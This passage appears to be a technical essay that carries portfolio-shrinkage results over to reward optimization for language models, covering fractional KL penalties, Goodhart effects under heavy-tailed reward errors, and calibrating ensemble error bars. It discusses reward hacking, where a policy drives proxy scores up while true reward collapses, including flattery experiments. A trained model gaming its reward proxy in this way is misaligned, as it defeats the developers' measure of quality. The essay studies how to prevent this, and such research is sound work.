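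Scaling down the plug-in holdings moves money into the safe asset. Another remedy, Kan and Zhou's three-fund rule, also moves some into the minimum-variance portfolio, the mix of risky assets with the lowest variance. Calculating that mix requires the covariances but not the average returns, which are harder to estimate. The rule in effect shrinks every asset's estimated average return toward a common value instead of toward zero. In textbook theory, an investor who knew the true values would not need this extra portfolio, so estimation error is the only reason to hold it.

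Garlappi, Uppal and Wang proposed a more pessimistic rule, under which an investor buys risky assets only if the sample value of θ² exceeds a threshold. Kan and Zhou set the threshold so that, if the risky assets were worthless, the investor would buy none 99% of the time. In the example the threshold is about 0.23, so the investor usually buys none.

Kan and Zhou compared these rules for an investor with γ = 3, using average returns and covariances from portfolios of US stocks. The numbers are average utilities in percent per month.

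| Rule | 10 assets, 120 months | 10 assets, 240 months | 10 assets, 480 months | 25 assets, 120 months | 25 assets, 240 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All true values known | 0.419 | 0.419 | 0.419 | 1.977 | 1.977 |
| Best scale, θ² known | 0.088 | 0.150 | 0.224 | 0.559 | 0.937 |
| Best scale, θ² estimated | −0.007 | 0.102 | 0.194 | 0.415 | 0.851 |
| Three-fund rule, estimated | −0.053 | 0.107 | 0.206 | 0.600 | 1.002 |
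| Threshold rule | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.040 | 0.071 | 0.320 |
| Plug-in rule | −1.531 | −0.411 | 0.034 | −6.537 | −0.837 |

Having to estimate θ² removes the entire gain with 10 assets and 120 months, even with the adjusted estimate, but only 13% of it with 480 months. A badly estimated correction is still far better than none, since the plug-in rule loses 1.5% a month where the estimated scale roughly breaks even. The three-fund rule is usually the best of the rules an investor could actually follow, although it does slightly worse with 10 assets and 120 months because it requires more estimates from very little data. The threshold rule avoids losses in all these cases but gives up most of the gain once there is enough data to earn one.

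### Equal weights

An investor can also skip estimation and put an equal share of the money in each asset. DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) compared equal weights with Markowitz's rule and almost all of its more sophisticated extensions. *How Much Should Portfolios Shrink?* (Han, 2019) reports that none of these rules consistently beat equal weights. The result challenged decades of portfolio theory and prompted several replies.

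Tu and Zhou (2011), in *Markowitz meets Talmud*, pointed out that equal weights can win because they happen to be close to the best portfolio. In one simulation that DeMiguel and colleagues had studied, with 25 assets and γ = 3, equal weights earn a utility of 3.89% a year out of a possible 4.17%, while the plug-in rule earns only 3.30% even with 6,000 months of data. If γ is 1, the best portfolio holds much more in risky assets, and equal weights earn 6.63% out of a possible 12.50%. The plug-in rule overtakes them by the time it has 3,000 months of data, which is still 250 years.

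Tu and Zhou proposed mixing the estimated portfolio with an equally weighted one, with weight δ on the estimated portfolio and 1 − δ on equal weights. Equal weights are biased but have no estimation noise, while the estimated portfolio has little or no bias but a lot of noise. If π₁ is the squared error of equal weights and π₂ is the average squared error of the estimated portfolio, the best δ is π₁/(π₁ + π₂). When the two errors are equal, the best mix is half and half, and it loses half as much utility as either portfolio alone.

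They then tested the mixtures on five of the data sets that DeMiguel and colleagues had used. Each month they estimated the portfolios from the previous 120 months and recorded the next month's return. The table gives utilities in % a year for γ = 3.

| Data set | Assets | Equal weights | Plug-in rule | Three-fund rule | Three-fund rule mixed with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US industries and the market | 11 | 3.66 | −38.18 | −3.59 | 3.02 |
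| International portfolios | 9 | 3.26 | −18.30 | −3.42 | 1.79 |
| Market, size and value factors | 3 | 4.33 | 4.90 | 9.51 | 8.54 |
| Fama–French portfolios and one factor | 21 | 5.27 | −100.69 | 20.75 | 28.97 |
| Fama–French portfolios and four factors | 24 | 5.92 | −128.59 | 22.01 | 29.35 |

Equal weights did better than the mixture on the industry and international data, but the mixture earned about two to five times as much on the other three data sets. With 240 months of data, the mixture also did better on the industry data and almost matched equal weights on the international data. Equal weights are therefore a strong default, especially when assets have similar average returns, but these results don't support giving up on estimation.

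Kan, Wang and Zhou, in *Optimal Portfolio Choice with Estimation Risk*, studied investors who must keep all their money in risky assets, as many stock funds do. Their rule adds a scaled version of the estimated holdings to the minimum-variance portfolio. Before trading costs, it generally compared well with equal weights and other simple rules, but costs of 0.2% per trade reduced its lead and sometimes reversed it. Versions that also shrank the covariance matrix held up better. The right scale can be very small when there are many assets. With 100 assets and 120 months of data, any scale above 0.048 makes the investor worse off than holding the minimum-variance portfolio, however good the assets are.

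Han objects to the original comparison for a different reason. DeMiguel and colleagues compared only the risky part of each portfolio, rescaled so that the weights had the same total size. This puts rules designed for another purpose at a disadvantage. It also removes any effect of the scale c, because holding 26% or 100% of the plug-in amounts gives the same portfolio after rescaling. The comparison therefore gives some information about which risky assets a rule picks, but none about whether the rule chose the right amount of caution.

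### Errors in the correction

The best δ must also be estimated. In Tu and Zhou's simulations with 25 assets and 120 months, the best weight on the plug-in portfolio was 16%. Their estimates averaged 21%, with a standard deviation of 11 points, which was accurate enough to be useful. The estimates were much worse for a mixture of equal weights and a portfolio built from a one-factor model of returns. The best weight on the one-factor portfolio was 28.5%, but the estimates averaged 97%, with a standard deviation of only about one point. That small spread would have made the estimate look very reliable. For their tests on real data, Tu and Zhou replaced the estimated weight with a fixed 50%, which improved on the one-factor portfolio alone in all seven data sets.

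Han measured how much such errors reduce the utility of several rules. With 60 months of data, using estimated coefficients instead of the true ones cut the utility of the three-fund rule by about two thirds and that of Tu and Zhou's basic mixture by about half. The loss shrank quickly with more data but was still significant at 240 months.

Han's solution was to shrink the finished portfolio again by moving it part of the way toward equal weights. In simulations with 60 months of data, a mixture already meant to be optimal earned 20% of the best possible utility. Moving it a further 25% of the way toward equal weights raised that share to 29%, and moving it 40% of the way raised the share to 31%. The results also varied much less between samples.

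The two adjustments deal with different errors, so this is not the double counting that Li warned about. The formula allows for errors in the estimated returns and covariances but assumes that its own coefficients are exact. The extra shrinkage allows for errors in those coefficients. With enough data the coefficients become accurate, and the extra shrinkage then starts to reduce utility.

More data doesn't always make it safe to be less cautious. In another simulation, Han drew the data from average returns that differed from the true ones by random errors of about 20%. Without the extra shrinkage, all the estimated mixtures had negative utility at every sample size, and they got worse with more data. Their formulas assumed that a longer sample meant a smaller error, so they put more weight on the estimated portfolio, even though the errors in the average returns stayed the same. The portfolios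 with extra shrinkage had positive utility and improved as the sample grew.

The portfolio the investor shrinks toward also matters. Moving halfway toward fixed equal weights cuts the variance of the holdings to a quarter. Repeatedly moving halfway toward the current portfolio only averages a series of noisy portfolios, because each month's portfolio came from that month's noisy estimates. In Han's tests on 13 sets of real returns, shrinking toward equal weights improved results substantially, while shrinking toward the current portfolio added little. Shrinking toward the current portfolio also led to more trading in the long run, even though the usual reason for staying close to it is to save on trading.

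In Han's method, the investor sets the strength of the extra shrinkage each month to whichever value would have given the highest utility in the test so far. This did better than any of the fixed strengths Han tried.

### How a wrong constraint can help

In Tu and Zhou's mixture, the weights on the estimated portfolio and the equal-weight portfolio must add up to one. *On the Combination of Naive and Mean-Variance Portfolio Strategies* (Lassance, Vanderveken and Vrins, 2023) shows that this constraint lowers utility in theory. An investor who wants less of the estimated portfolio has to buy more of the equal-weight one, even if the safe asset would be better. In the paper's example, with 25 stock portfolios, 120 months of data and γ = 5, the best mixture puts 7% of the money in the safe asset with the constraint and 55% without it.

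But without the constraint, the investor has to estimate another weight. The best unconstrained weight on the equal-weight portfolio is proportional to that portfolio's average return, which is hard to estimate, and nothing limits how large the weight can get. Under the constraint, both weights stay between zero and one. Lassance, Vanderveken and Vrins calculated what happens when this average return is the only thing the investor has to estimate. In their example, the constraint is exactly right only at γ = 1.86, but it gives better results on average than dropping it for any γ between about 0.2 and 3.5.

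Their tests on six sets of real returns, after trading costs, show that a wrong constraint can do less damage than the estimation error it prevents, provided it isn't too wrong. With 120 months of data and γ = 5, the constrained mixture beat the unconstrained one on four of the six sets. At γ = 10 it did worse on all six, and on five of them its utility was negative, so the investor would have been better off in the safe asset.

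To avoid choosing between the unconstrained and constrained weights, the three authors shrink the first toward the second. They shrink it more when γ is close to the value that makes the constraint correct, and less when there is a lot of data. At γ = 5 and 120 months, the shrunken weight did better than the unconstrained one in all six data sets, although the full constraint was still better in four. At γ = 10, it did only slightly worse than the unconstrained weight and avoided the constraint's large losses.

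Han found something similar for a ban on short selling (betting that an asset's price will fall). The best portfolios in Han's data involved a lot of short selling, so the ban was clearly wrong. It still improved the plug-in rule when there were fewer than 360 months of data, because it prevented the extreme holdings that estimation errors produce. With longer samples, the ban made the rule perform worse.

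### Penalizing variable results

All the formulas so far maximize average utility over many possible samples, but an investor gets only one. Lassance, Martín-Utrera and Simaan (2021), in *A Robust Approach to Optimal Portfolio Choice with Parameter Uncertainty*, calculated how much utility varies between samples. With 25 stock portfolios, 120 months of data and γ = 3, the standard deviation of the plug-in rule's utility is 29 times that of the minimum-variance portfolio.

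One proposal is to maximize the average utility minus λ times its standard deviation. This has the same form as the penalized reward μ − κσ, except that σ is now the variability of the whole procedure's results instead of the error bar on one option. In the proposal's example, an investor divides money between the plug-in portfolio and the minimum-variance one. Average utility is highest when the plug-in portfolio has a weight of 0.147. With λ = 2, the best weight falls to 0.0885, which reduces the standard deviation of utility by 21% and the average by only 3.6%.

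The 3.6% figure slightly understates the loss, because much of the utility comes from the minimum-variance portfolio in either case. Utility is a quadratic function of the weight, so cutting the weight by 40% loses about 16% of the utility that the plug-in portfolio adds, which is still modest for a cut of that size.

These numbers are for an investor who knows the best weight. In simulations where returns weren't normally distributed and the weights had to be estimated, the more cautious mixture also had the higher average utility. In tests on seven sets of real returns, it did better on most measures, including after trading costs. Penalizing variability therefore seems to work partly as insurance against errors in the weight.

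The same paper shows that worst-case pessimism is a form of shrinkage. If an investor assumes the least favourable average returns within a certain distance of the estimates and picks the best portfolio for that case, the result is exactly a mixture of the plug-in and minimum-variance portfolios. A larger distance puts less weight on the plug-in portfolio. Each level of pessimism therefore corresponds to a shrinkage factor, so finding a good factor also determines how pessimistic to be.

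### When returns have fat tails

The formulas above also assume that returns follow a normal distribution, although large gains and losses are more common in real markets. Kan and Lassance (2024), in *Optimal Portfolio Choice with Fat Tails and Parameter Uncertainty*, derived the best scale for a broad family of distributions with fat tails. The covariance factor in c* stays the same, while the other factor becomes

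k₁θ² / (k₂θ² + k₃N/T).

The constants k₁, k₂ and k₃ all equal 1 for normal returns. Fat tails raise the variance of the estimated portfolio's return by more than they raise its average, so the best scale is lower. The effect is strongest with many assets and few months of data.

In six sets of real stock returns with 120 months of data, allowing for fat tails reduced the weight on the plug-in portfolio by 24% on average. In the three-fund rule, it reduced the weight on the minimum-variance portfolio by 49%, because that portfolio is less safe than it seems when returns are assumed to be normal. For an investor with γ = 1, these changes added an average of 12.6 percentage points of utility a year after trading costs. With only 60 months of data, they added 32.9 points. The gains are large partly because an investor with low risk aversion takes big positions, and partly because the original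 rules often had negative utility.

Kan and Lassance simulated returns with moderately fat tails and 120 months of data, and compared three-fund rules that did and did not assume normal returns. Wrongly assuming normality reduced performance by 0.7 percentage points a year when the investor knew the values that go into the coefficients, and by 7.7 points when the investor had to estimate them. This difference explains much of the disagreement with earlier research, which had found that fat tails hardly matter. For example, Lassance, Vanderveken and Vrins assumed that the investor knew the values, and put the loss from ignoring fat tails at less than a hundredth of a percentage point a month for their unconstrained mixture with γ = 5.

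The two errors make each other worse. Assuming normal returns leads to larger holdings of the estimated portfolios, and larger holdings increase the loss from any error in the coefficients. Either error will therefore appear harmless in a study that assumes the other away.

Kan and Lassance also tried choosing the scale without a formula. They divided each sample into five parts, built a portfolio from four and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each part, then picked the scale with the best held-out results. This often beat the formula that assumes normal returns but generally did worse than the one that assumes fat tails. Held-out testing can protect an investor from a bad assumption, but a better assumption can help more when data are scarce.

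## Carrying the rule over to reward optimization

An engineer who optimizes a proxy reward decides how far to move a policy toward responses the proxy scores highly, much as an investor decides how much money to put behind an uncertain estimate. If the errors are normally distributed and moving the policy has a real downside, both should do only a fraction of what they would do with exact estimates, and the same formula gives the fraction. The parallel fails for other kinds of error, and for some of them no fraction is small enough.

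### The fraction when errors are normal

If reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of coefficient β succeeds completely, the new probability of each response is its reference probability times exp(proxy/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. More generally, each response can be given the weight exp(η × proxy), where η is the strength of the reweighting. An engineer who trusts the proxy completely uses η = 1/β, which is the plug-in rule for this problem.

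Suppose that among the reference policy's responses, true reward has a mean of zero and variance s². The proxy equals true reward plus an independent error with mean zero and variance τ², and both are normal. Exponential reweighting then shifts the averages and leaves the variances alone. The average proxy reward rises by η(s² + τ²), but the average true reward rises by only ηs². The KL divergence from the reference is η²(s² + τ²)/2. If each nat of divergence really costs β units of reward, the net gain is

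ηs² − βη²(s² + τ²)/2.

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, judge trained policies by the same measure, true reward minus a KL cost. The formula has the same shape as the growth rate of a bet, with the KL cost in place of volatility drag. Its slope, s² − βη(s² + τ²), is zero at

η* = (1/β) × s²/(s² + τ²).

This is a fractional Kelly rule with the fraction Li derived for a bettor who picks from a pool of strategies with varying edges.

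With s² = τ² = 1 and β = 0.5, the plug-in choice is η = 2. This raises true reward by 2 but moves the policy 4 nats from the reference, which incurs a penalty of 2, so the net gain is zero. Half that strength, η = 1, raises true reward by 1 and moves the policy 1 nat from the reference, for a net gain of 0.5. With an exact proxy, the net gain could have been 1.

To get η = 1, the engineer can either train with a KL coefficient of 1 instead of 0.5, or halve every proxy score and keep the coefficient at 0.5. The two are equivalent, just as shrinking the estimate and shrinking the stake were for Rising and Wyner's portfolios. In general, the training coefficient should be the real penalty per nat multiplied by 1 + τ²/s².

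The plug-in choice keeps a share 1 − τ²/s² of the net gain that an exact proxy would allow, so it is worse than no optimization if the errors vary more than true reward does. *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* (2026) proves the same result in terms of distance, without requiring independent errors. The proxy-optimized policy's KL divergence from the ideal policy equals the reference policy's divergence from it, multiplied by the ratio of error variance to true-reward variance. In the example this ratio is 1, so the plug-in policy is as far from the ideal as the reference policy is.

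The fraction of the proxy gain that is real can be estimated from the reward model's accuracy, meaning how often it picks the better of two responses. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) connects the two using the same normal model. Under those assumptions, an accuracy of 65% corresponds to a fraction of about 0.21, 75% to exactly 0.5, and 85% to about 0.79. These are rough guides, partly because human labels contain mistakes, which lower the measured accuracy.

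The error may also be correlated with true reward. If their covariance is c, the fraction becomes (s² + c)/(s² + τ² + 2c), which Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) derived in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* for selection by a high proxy score. This fraction is the slope of the line that best predicts true reward from the proxy, so an engineer with some trusted measurements can estimate it directly. Using the slope also helps avoid the double counting Li warned about. If the fitting method has already halved the scores in the example, the error has a negative covariance with true reward and the slope is 1, so no further shrinkage is needed.

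### When more optimization lowers true reward

Volatility drag reduces a gambler's wealth, but the KL cost may only stand for harms that an engineer suspects and hasn't measured. If leaving the reference policy does no harm in itself, the formula reduces to ηs², which keeps rising with η. Too much caution then gives up some of the gain. Too little only uses more computation, whereas staking twice the right amount stops a gambler's wealth from growing.

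Under the same formulas, the gain at KL divergence K equals s√(2K) times the correlation between proxy and true reward. Aouad and colleagues prove that if true rewards are normal, no policy can gain more than s√(2K), however good its proxy. At 1 nat, the limit in the example is 1.41, and the noisy proxy reaches 1.00. The gain is 29% below the limit at every K, so the errors reduce the gain but don't stop it from rising as K grows.

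If the errors are normal but correlated with true reward, the gain becomes η(s² + c), which is still a straight line in η. True reward falls from the first step if c is below −s², and otherwise it never falls. For true reward to rise and later fall, as it did in the curves Gao and colleagues measured, the errors must not be jointly normal with true reward. They attributed most of the decline to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers might be better throughout the training data, so the reward model learns to favour length, and optimization then pushes length past the point where it helps.

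This is hard to detect early in training. *Steered Not Stirred* (Sargood, Gallup and colleagues, 2026) shows that the change in average true reward equals the covariance, under the reference policy, between true reward and the relative weights that the reweighting assigns. For small η, this is close to η times the covariance between true reward and proxy, even when neither is normally distributed. So almost any proxy that is positively correlated with true reward helps at first, but later results depend on responses that hardly affect this covariance.

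Dandapanthula and colleagues study a simple population of this kind, with one good output and a rare group of bad outputs that the proxy scores above it. Suppose the normal example also contains such a group, made up of one response in 100,000, with a true reward of −2 and a proxy score of 8. These responses add only 0.001 to the error variance, and a sample of 10,000 reference responses has a 90% chance of containing none of them. As η increases, true reward at first follows the normal formula and reaches about 1.1 near η = 1.3. It then falls to −0.48 at the plug-in value of η = 2, where the formula predicts 2, and to −1.85 at η = 3.

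Fractional Kelly would have prevented the damage here, since true reward at η = 1 is still 0.97. But that is luck, because the fraction came from s² and τ², which contain almost no information about the rare responses. If the proxy had scored those responses 12 instead of 8, true reward at η = 1 would have been −0.12.

The errors that matter are the ones on responses that optimization makes common. For rewards that aren't normally distributed, *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* replaces the error variance under the reference policy with an average of the error variances under a series of policies from the ideal one to the proxy-optimized one, with more weight toward the proxy-optimized end. Dandapanthula and colleagues bound the lost net gain by 1/(2β) times the error variance on the responses that experts labelled, times a coverage factor that is large if optimization could favour responses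 that are rare among the labelled ones. In their experiments on clinical notes and on flattery, correcting an automated judge with labels on the base model's typical responses did not stop the reward hacking.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Strictly, a distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the square-root growth of reward with KL divergence to the reward having lighter tails under the reference policy, such as those of a normal distribution. With heavy tails, a KL limit does not bound the average proxy reward.

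*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this by constructing a policy that behaves almost exactly like the reference but occasionally gives a response with an enormous proxy score. For instance, suppose that under the reference the chance of a proxy score above x is 1/x³ for x above 1, which gives an average score of 1.5. Scores above 10,000 then occur once in a trillion responses and average 15,000. A policy that produces them once in a thousand responses raises the average proxy reward by 15. Its KL divergence from the reference is only about 0.02 nats, because the other 99.9% of its behaviour is unchanged. If it instead produces scores above a million once in 100,000 responses, the average rises by the same 15 with a divergence of about 0.0003 nats. If the proxy scores were normally distributed with the same standard deviation, a divergence of 0.02 nats could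 raise the average by at most 0.17.

If the high scores come from errors and true reward is light-tailed, the policy's true reward barely differs from the reference's, even though its average proxy reward can be arbitrarily high with almost no KL divergence from the reference. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being useful once people make it a target.

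Using a smaller Kelly fraction doesn't help when the proxy reward has a heavy tail. Exponential reweighting requires the average of exp(η × proxy) to be finite, and with a heavy tail it is infinite for every η above zero. Real reward models score texts of limited length, so their scores are bounded and the average is finite, but a few extreme responses can still dominate it.

Training may never find such responses. Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, for signs of heavy tails. The larger model's scores on ordinary responses looked approximately normal, although its scores on random text were harder to classify. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that used the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would have moved about 13 nats from the reference and gained only about 0.02 points of reward. *Tail-Aware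 Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also describes widely used open reward models as often roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts.

Zhang and colleagues therefore created heavy tails on purpose. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model against a small reward model, the proxy, and evaluated the results with a stronger one. Before training, they raised the absolute value of each proxy score to the sixth, eighth or tenth power and kept its sign. With an ordinary KL penalty, the transformed proxy reward generally kept rising, while the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed. The transformation preserved the order of the scores, so best-of-N would have chosen the same responses with or without it. The gaps between scores can therefore affect reinforcement learning even when the ranking stays the same.

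In the same experiment, the stronger model's score usually rose and then levelled off when the penalty used Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in a response's probability more heavily than KL divergence does. In the example with scores above 10,000, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 13.8 nats, compared with 0.02 for KL divergence. Part of the improvement may simply come from a stronger penalty, since Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than KL divergence and the coefficient was 1 in both cases.

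Another remedy is to limit the scores themselves, but Kwa and colleagues point out that this can introduce a new error if the extreme values are real, as they are for a trading program's profits. Best-of-N can make any response at most N times as likely as before, whereas the policy in the example made its extreme responses a billion times as likely. Even so, Gui and colleagues showed that if the errors are independent and heavy-tailed, the quality of best-of-N's chosen response eventually falls back to that of a random response as N grows.

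Even light-tailed errors can be unsafe if their size depends on the response. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, true reward is normal with variance 1, and the error averages zero at every level of true reward. The error has a standard deviation of 2 for responses within one unit of the average true reward, and all other responses have no error. As selection gets stricter, nearly all the chosen responses come from this noisy middle group, so their average true reward ends up no higher than 1. If the errors were normal and independent of true reward, that average would grow without limit.

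Majka and El-Mhamdi give a worse case, in which true reward can't go below zero and heavy-tailed errors tend to be largest on the worst responses. Strict selection drives true reward to zero, below the reference average. Oddly, true reward falls faster when the tail of the error is somewhat lighter. The relationship between errors and response quality can therefore matter as much as the size of the errors.

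### Shrinking an estimate or subtracting from it

The fraction s²/(s² + τ²) assumes that every response has the same error variance. In that case, subtracting a multiple of the error bar has no effect, because it lowers every score by the same amount and rescaling the probabilities cancels the change. The fraction, whether it enters through η or the KL coefficient, corrects for how unreliable the proxy is overall, while the multipliers κ and λ correct only for differences in reliability between responses.

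Shrinkage can also handle such differences. If the default value is m and a response has score y and error bar σ, the shrunken estimate is

m + (y − m) × s²/(s² + σ²).

The formula barely changes a precise score but moves a very noisy one nearly all the way to the default. *SAGE* (2026), a method for automatically improving language-model prompts, applies it to the gains from successive rounds. The raw gains add up to 29.4%, which the optimizer's curse inflates. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) uses experiment-specific shrinkage factors for product tests at Meta. In simulations and real tests, its method reduced bias more than existing methods and gave more accurate error bars.

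*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) subtracts a penalty from each action's estimated value and picks the action with the highest result. The penalty is larger for actions that appear less often in the data, which protects against the optimizer's curse, since the curse favours rarely tried actions. Subtraction requires neither a default nor s², but the guarantee depends on the data containing the best action often enough.

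Shrinkage and subtraction can make opposite choices. If the default is 0, s² is 1, and an unusual response has an error bar of 2, shrinkage divides the response's score by 5, while subtraction with κ = 2 lowers it by 4.

- If the score is 3, shrinkage gives 0.6 and subtraction gives −1. Against a plain response known to be worth 0.3, shrinkage picks the unusual one and subtraction picks the plain one.
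- If the score is 8, shrinkage gives 1.6 and subtraction gives 4. Against a plain response known to be worth 2, the choices are reversed.

Subtraction is more cautious than shrinkage for moderate scores and less cautious for very high ones. In this example, the two methods agree at a score of 5. Strong optimization finds the very high scores, so a fixed κ can be too strict early on and too lenient later. The methods also differ below the default, where shrinkage raises a noisy score and subtraction lowers it further.

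Shrinkage is the better method for someone who wants the highest average result and knows the right default and variances. Average true reward depends linearly on the reward of each response, so the best score to optimize is each response's expected reward given the evidence. With normal errors, this is the shrunken estimate, and nothing more needs to be subtracted. Abram made the same argument for betting full Kelly on a properly updated belief. Sargood and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for combining several proxies. They find that weak reweighting toward the best prediction of true reward is almost as good as weak reweighting toward the ideal combination.

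*Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits* (2023) makes a related objection to picking the action with the highest lower bound. Regret is how far the chosen action falls short of the best one, and an action's own lower bound doesn't measure that. The paper instead minimizes an upper bound on regret directly, which did better in its experiments.

Subtraction still makes sense for someone who especially dislikes bad outcomes or doesn't trust the default and variances. Hahami and colleagues show that whether to subtract depends on the purpose. They get a penalty of σ²/(2β) by assuming an adversary who can make the rewards worse but is itself penalized for doing so. When they instead average the weights exp(reward/β) over the possible rewards, they get a bonus of the same size, because an uncertain response might deserve a very large weight. The penalty is therefore a precaution, and it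 can be too large. If eight ensemble members score a response 2 and two score it −1, the mean is 1.4 and the variance is 1.6. With λ = 2, the penalized reward is −1.8, which is lower than any member's score.

### What a multiplier can repair

Suppose an engineer has to choose between two responses, A and B. The proxy scores A at 1.2 and B at 1.6, and the true standard deviations of its errors are 0.2 for A and 1.0 for B. With a default of 0 and s² = 1, the shrunken estimates are 1.15 for A and 0.80 for B, so A is the better choice. (B would be better if true quality varied much more, with s² above about 2.8.) The engineer chooses using the penalized score μ − κσ, and the table shows which values of κ lead to A.

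| Stated error bars | Bar for A | Bar for B | A wins if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.2 | 1.0 | κ is above 0.5 |
| All half the true width | 0.1 | 0.5 | κ is above 1 |
| Ranked wrongly | 0.6 | 0.3 | never, for κ of zero or more |
| B's main error shared by all ensemble members | 0.2 | 0.2 | never |

With correct error bars, A's penalized score is 1.2 − 0.2κ and B's is 1.6 − κ, so A overtakes B at κ = 0.5. If both error bars are half their correct size, doubling κ restores the original penalties. When all the error bars are wrong by the same factor, an engineer can therefore correct for it without knowing the factor, by trying several values of κ and checking the results against trusted measurements.

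If the error bars are too narrow by a factor of k, the engineer must multiply κ by k but λ by k², because λ multiplies the variance. Here A wins with correct bars if λ is above 0.42, but with halved bars λ must be above 1.67, four times as much. A λ taken from theory, such as the 1/(2β) that Hahami and colleagues propose, is therefore more sensitive to a scale error than κ would be.

With the wrongly ranked error bars, B starts 0.4 ahead, and each unit of κ adds another 0.3 to its lead. An engineer who responds to bad results by increasing κ therefore strengthens the preference for B. Shrinkage doesn't help either, since it gives 0.88 for A and 1.47 for B.

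In the last row, every member of the ensemble makes the same error on B, so their scores vary as little for B as for A. The penalty therefore lowers both scores equally, and B stays 0.4 ahead at any κ. Before choosing a multiplier, the engineer needs to compare the error bars with errors measured from outside the ensemble.

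## Testing the error bars before relying on them

A few dozen trusted measurements can reveal a large mistake in an ensemble's error bars. The order of the checks matters, because each one relies on those before it:

1. Put the ensemble members' scores on a common scale.
2. Compare the error bars with the actual errors on responses that have trusted measurements.
3. See whether responses with wider error bars have larger errors.
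4. Repeat all of this on responses from the optimized policy.

### A common scale

Comparison data show only which of two responses to a prompt is better, so adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores for that prompt fits the data equally well. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Helping or Herding?* that an ensemble's lowest or median score is meaningless if its members use different constants.

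Suppose one ensemble member scores two responses 1 and 2, and another scores them 7 and 4. The responses' lowest scores are 1 and 2, so a cautious rule that goes by the lowest score picks the second response. The members' scores differ by 6 on the first response and by 2 on the second, so the first looks three times as uncertain. Subtracting each member's average for the prompt changes the scores to −0.5 and 0.5 for one member, and 1.5 and −1.5 for the other. The lowest scores are now −0.5 and −1.5, so the cautious rule picks the first response. The members' scores now differ by 2 on both responses, so the two look equally uncertain.

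Eisenstein and colleagues dealt with this by adding a small term during training that pulls the two scores in each pair toward a sum of zero. Afrin and Shihab instead rescale the scores after training, subtracting each member's average and dividing by its spread, both computed on responses kept apart from training, search and final evaluation. They warn that one average per member isn't enough, because members can still have different offsets on a particular prompt, which add to the disagreement. An engineer can remove these offsets by centring each member's scores over a sample of responses to the same prompt, as in the example.

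The ensemble's average also needs to be in the same units as the trusted measurements. Otherwise, the difference between them is not a meaningful error.

### How much disagreement can miss

Afrin and Shihab's variance formula shows how much error disagreement can miss when the members share part of it. If J members have errors with the same variance V and an average correlation of ρ, the error of their mean has variance

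v = V × [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J].

v is V/J when the errors are independent and V when they are identical, in which case averaging doesn't help. The effective ensemble size, J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ), is the number of independent members whose mean would be as accurate as this ensemble's.

For five members with V = 1 and ρ = 0.6, the formula gives v = 0.68. The error of the mean therefore has a standard deviation of 0.82, and the five members are equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. Their scores vary around the mean with a variance of V(1 − ρ) = 0.4, or a standard deviation of 0.63, so the true error's standard deviation is about 1.3 times the ensemble's. An engineer who treats the members as independent measurements would divide 0.63 by √5 to get a standard error of 0.28, when the true value is 2.9 times that. Adding members would barely help, since even an unlimited number with this correlation are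 equivalent to only 1/ρ, or about 1.7, independent ones.

The table shows the same calculation for other correlations.

| Error correlation ρ | Effective size of five members | True error ÷ ensemble standard deviation | True error ÷ naive standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.0 | 6.8 |

The ensemble's standard deviation is right only when ρ is about 0.44, and otherwise it is too wide or too narrow. The scores alone aren't enough to estimate ρ, because shared error is indistinguishable from true quality in them.

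If ρ were the same for every response, this would be a scale error, and a larger κ would correct it. But shared errors may well be concentrated in certain responses, such as long ones, without making the members disagree more about them.

Small ensembles also estimate uncertainty imprecisely, even when their members' errors are independent. Hahami and colleagues note that a variance estimated from five members has a relative error of about 71%, which makes the standard deviation uncertain by roughly 36%. The optimizer's curse then applies to the error bars too. Among many equally uncertain responses, subtracting κσ favours those on which the five members happened to agree.

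### Comparing error bars with actual errors

For each response with a trusted measurement, an engineer can subtract the measurement from the ensemble's mean and divide the result by the error bar. If the error bars are calibrated, these ratios average zero and have a standard deviation of 1. A standard deviation of 2 means that the bars are half as wide as they should be. With 50 measurements and roughly normal errors, the estimated standard deviation is uncertain by only about 10%, so an engineer can detect a serious error in the bars' width with fairly few measurements.

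The measurements contain errors too. Afrin and Shihab show that if a judge's ratings have independent noise with variance τ², comparing the ensemble with that judge adds τ² to the apparent variance of the ensemble's error. The noise doesn't change how much the ensemble's members disagree, so it looks exactly like an error they all share. For example, suppose the error bars are 0.5 and the differences from the judge have a standard deviation of 1. The bars seem to be half the right width. But if the judge's noise has a standard deviation of 0.6, the ensemble's own error has a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.36) = 0.8, and the bars are too narrow by a factor of 1.6, not 2.

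When the judge's noise level is unknown, a second judge can help. The engineer subtracts each judge's ratings from the ensemble's mean to get two lists of apparent errors, then calculates the covariance between them. Each judge's noise affects only one list, so it doesn't contribute to the covariance, which equals the ensemble's true error variance. In Afrin and Shihab's simulation, the true variance was 0.625. As they raised the noise variance from 0 to 1, the one-judge estimate rose from 0.621 to 1.626, while the two-judge estimate stayed between 0.621 and 0.623.

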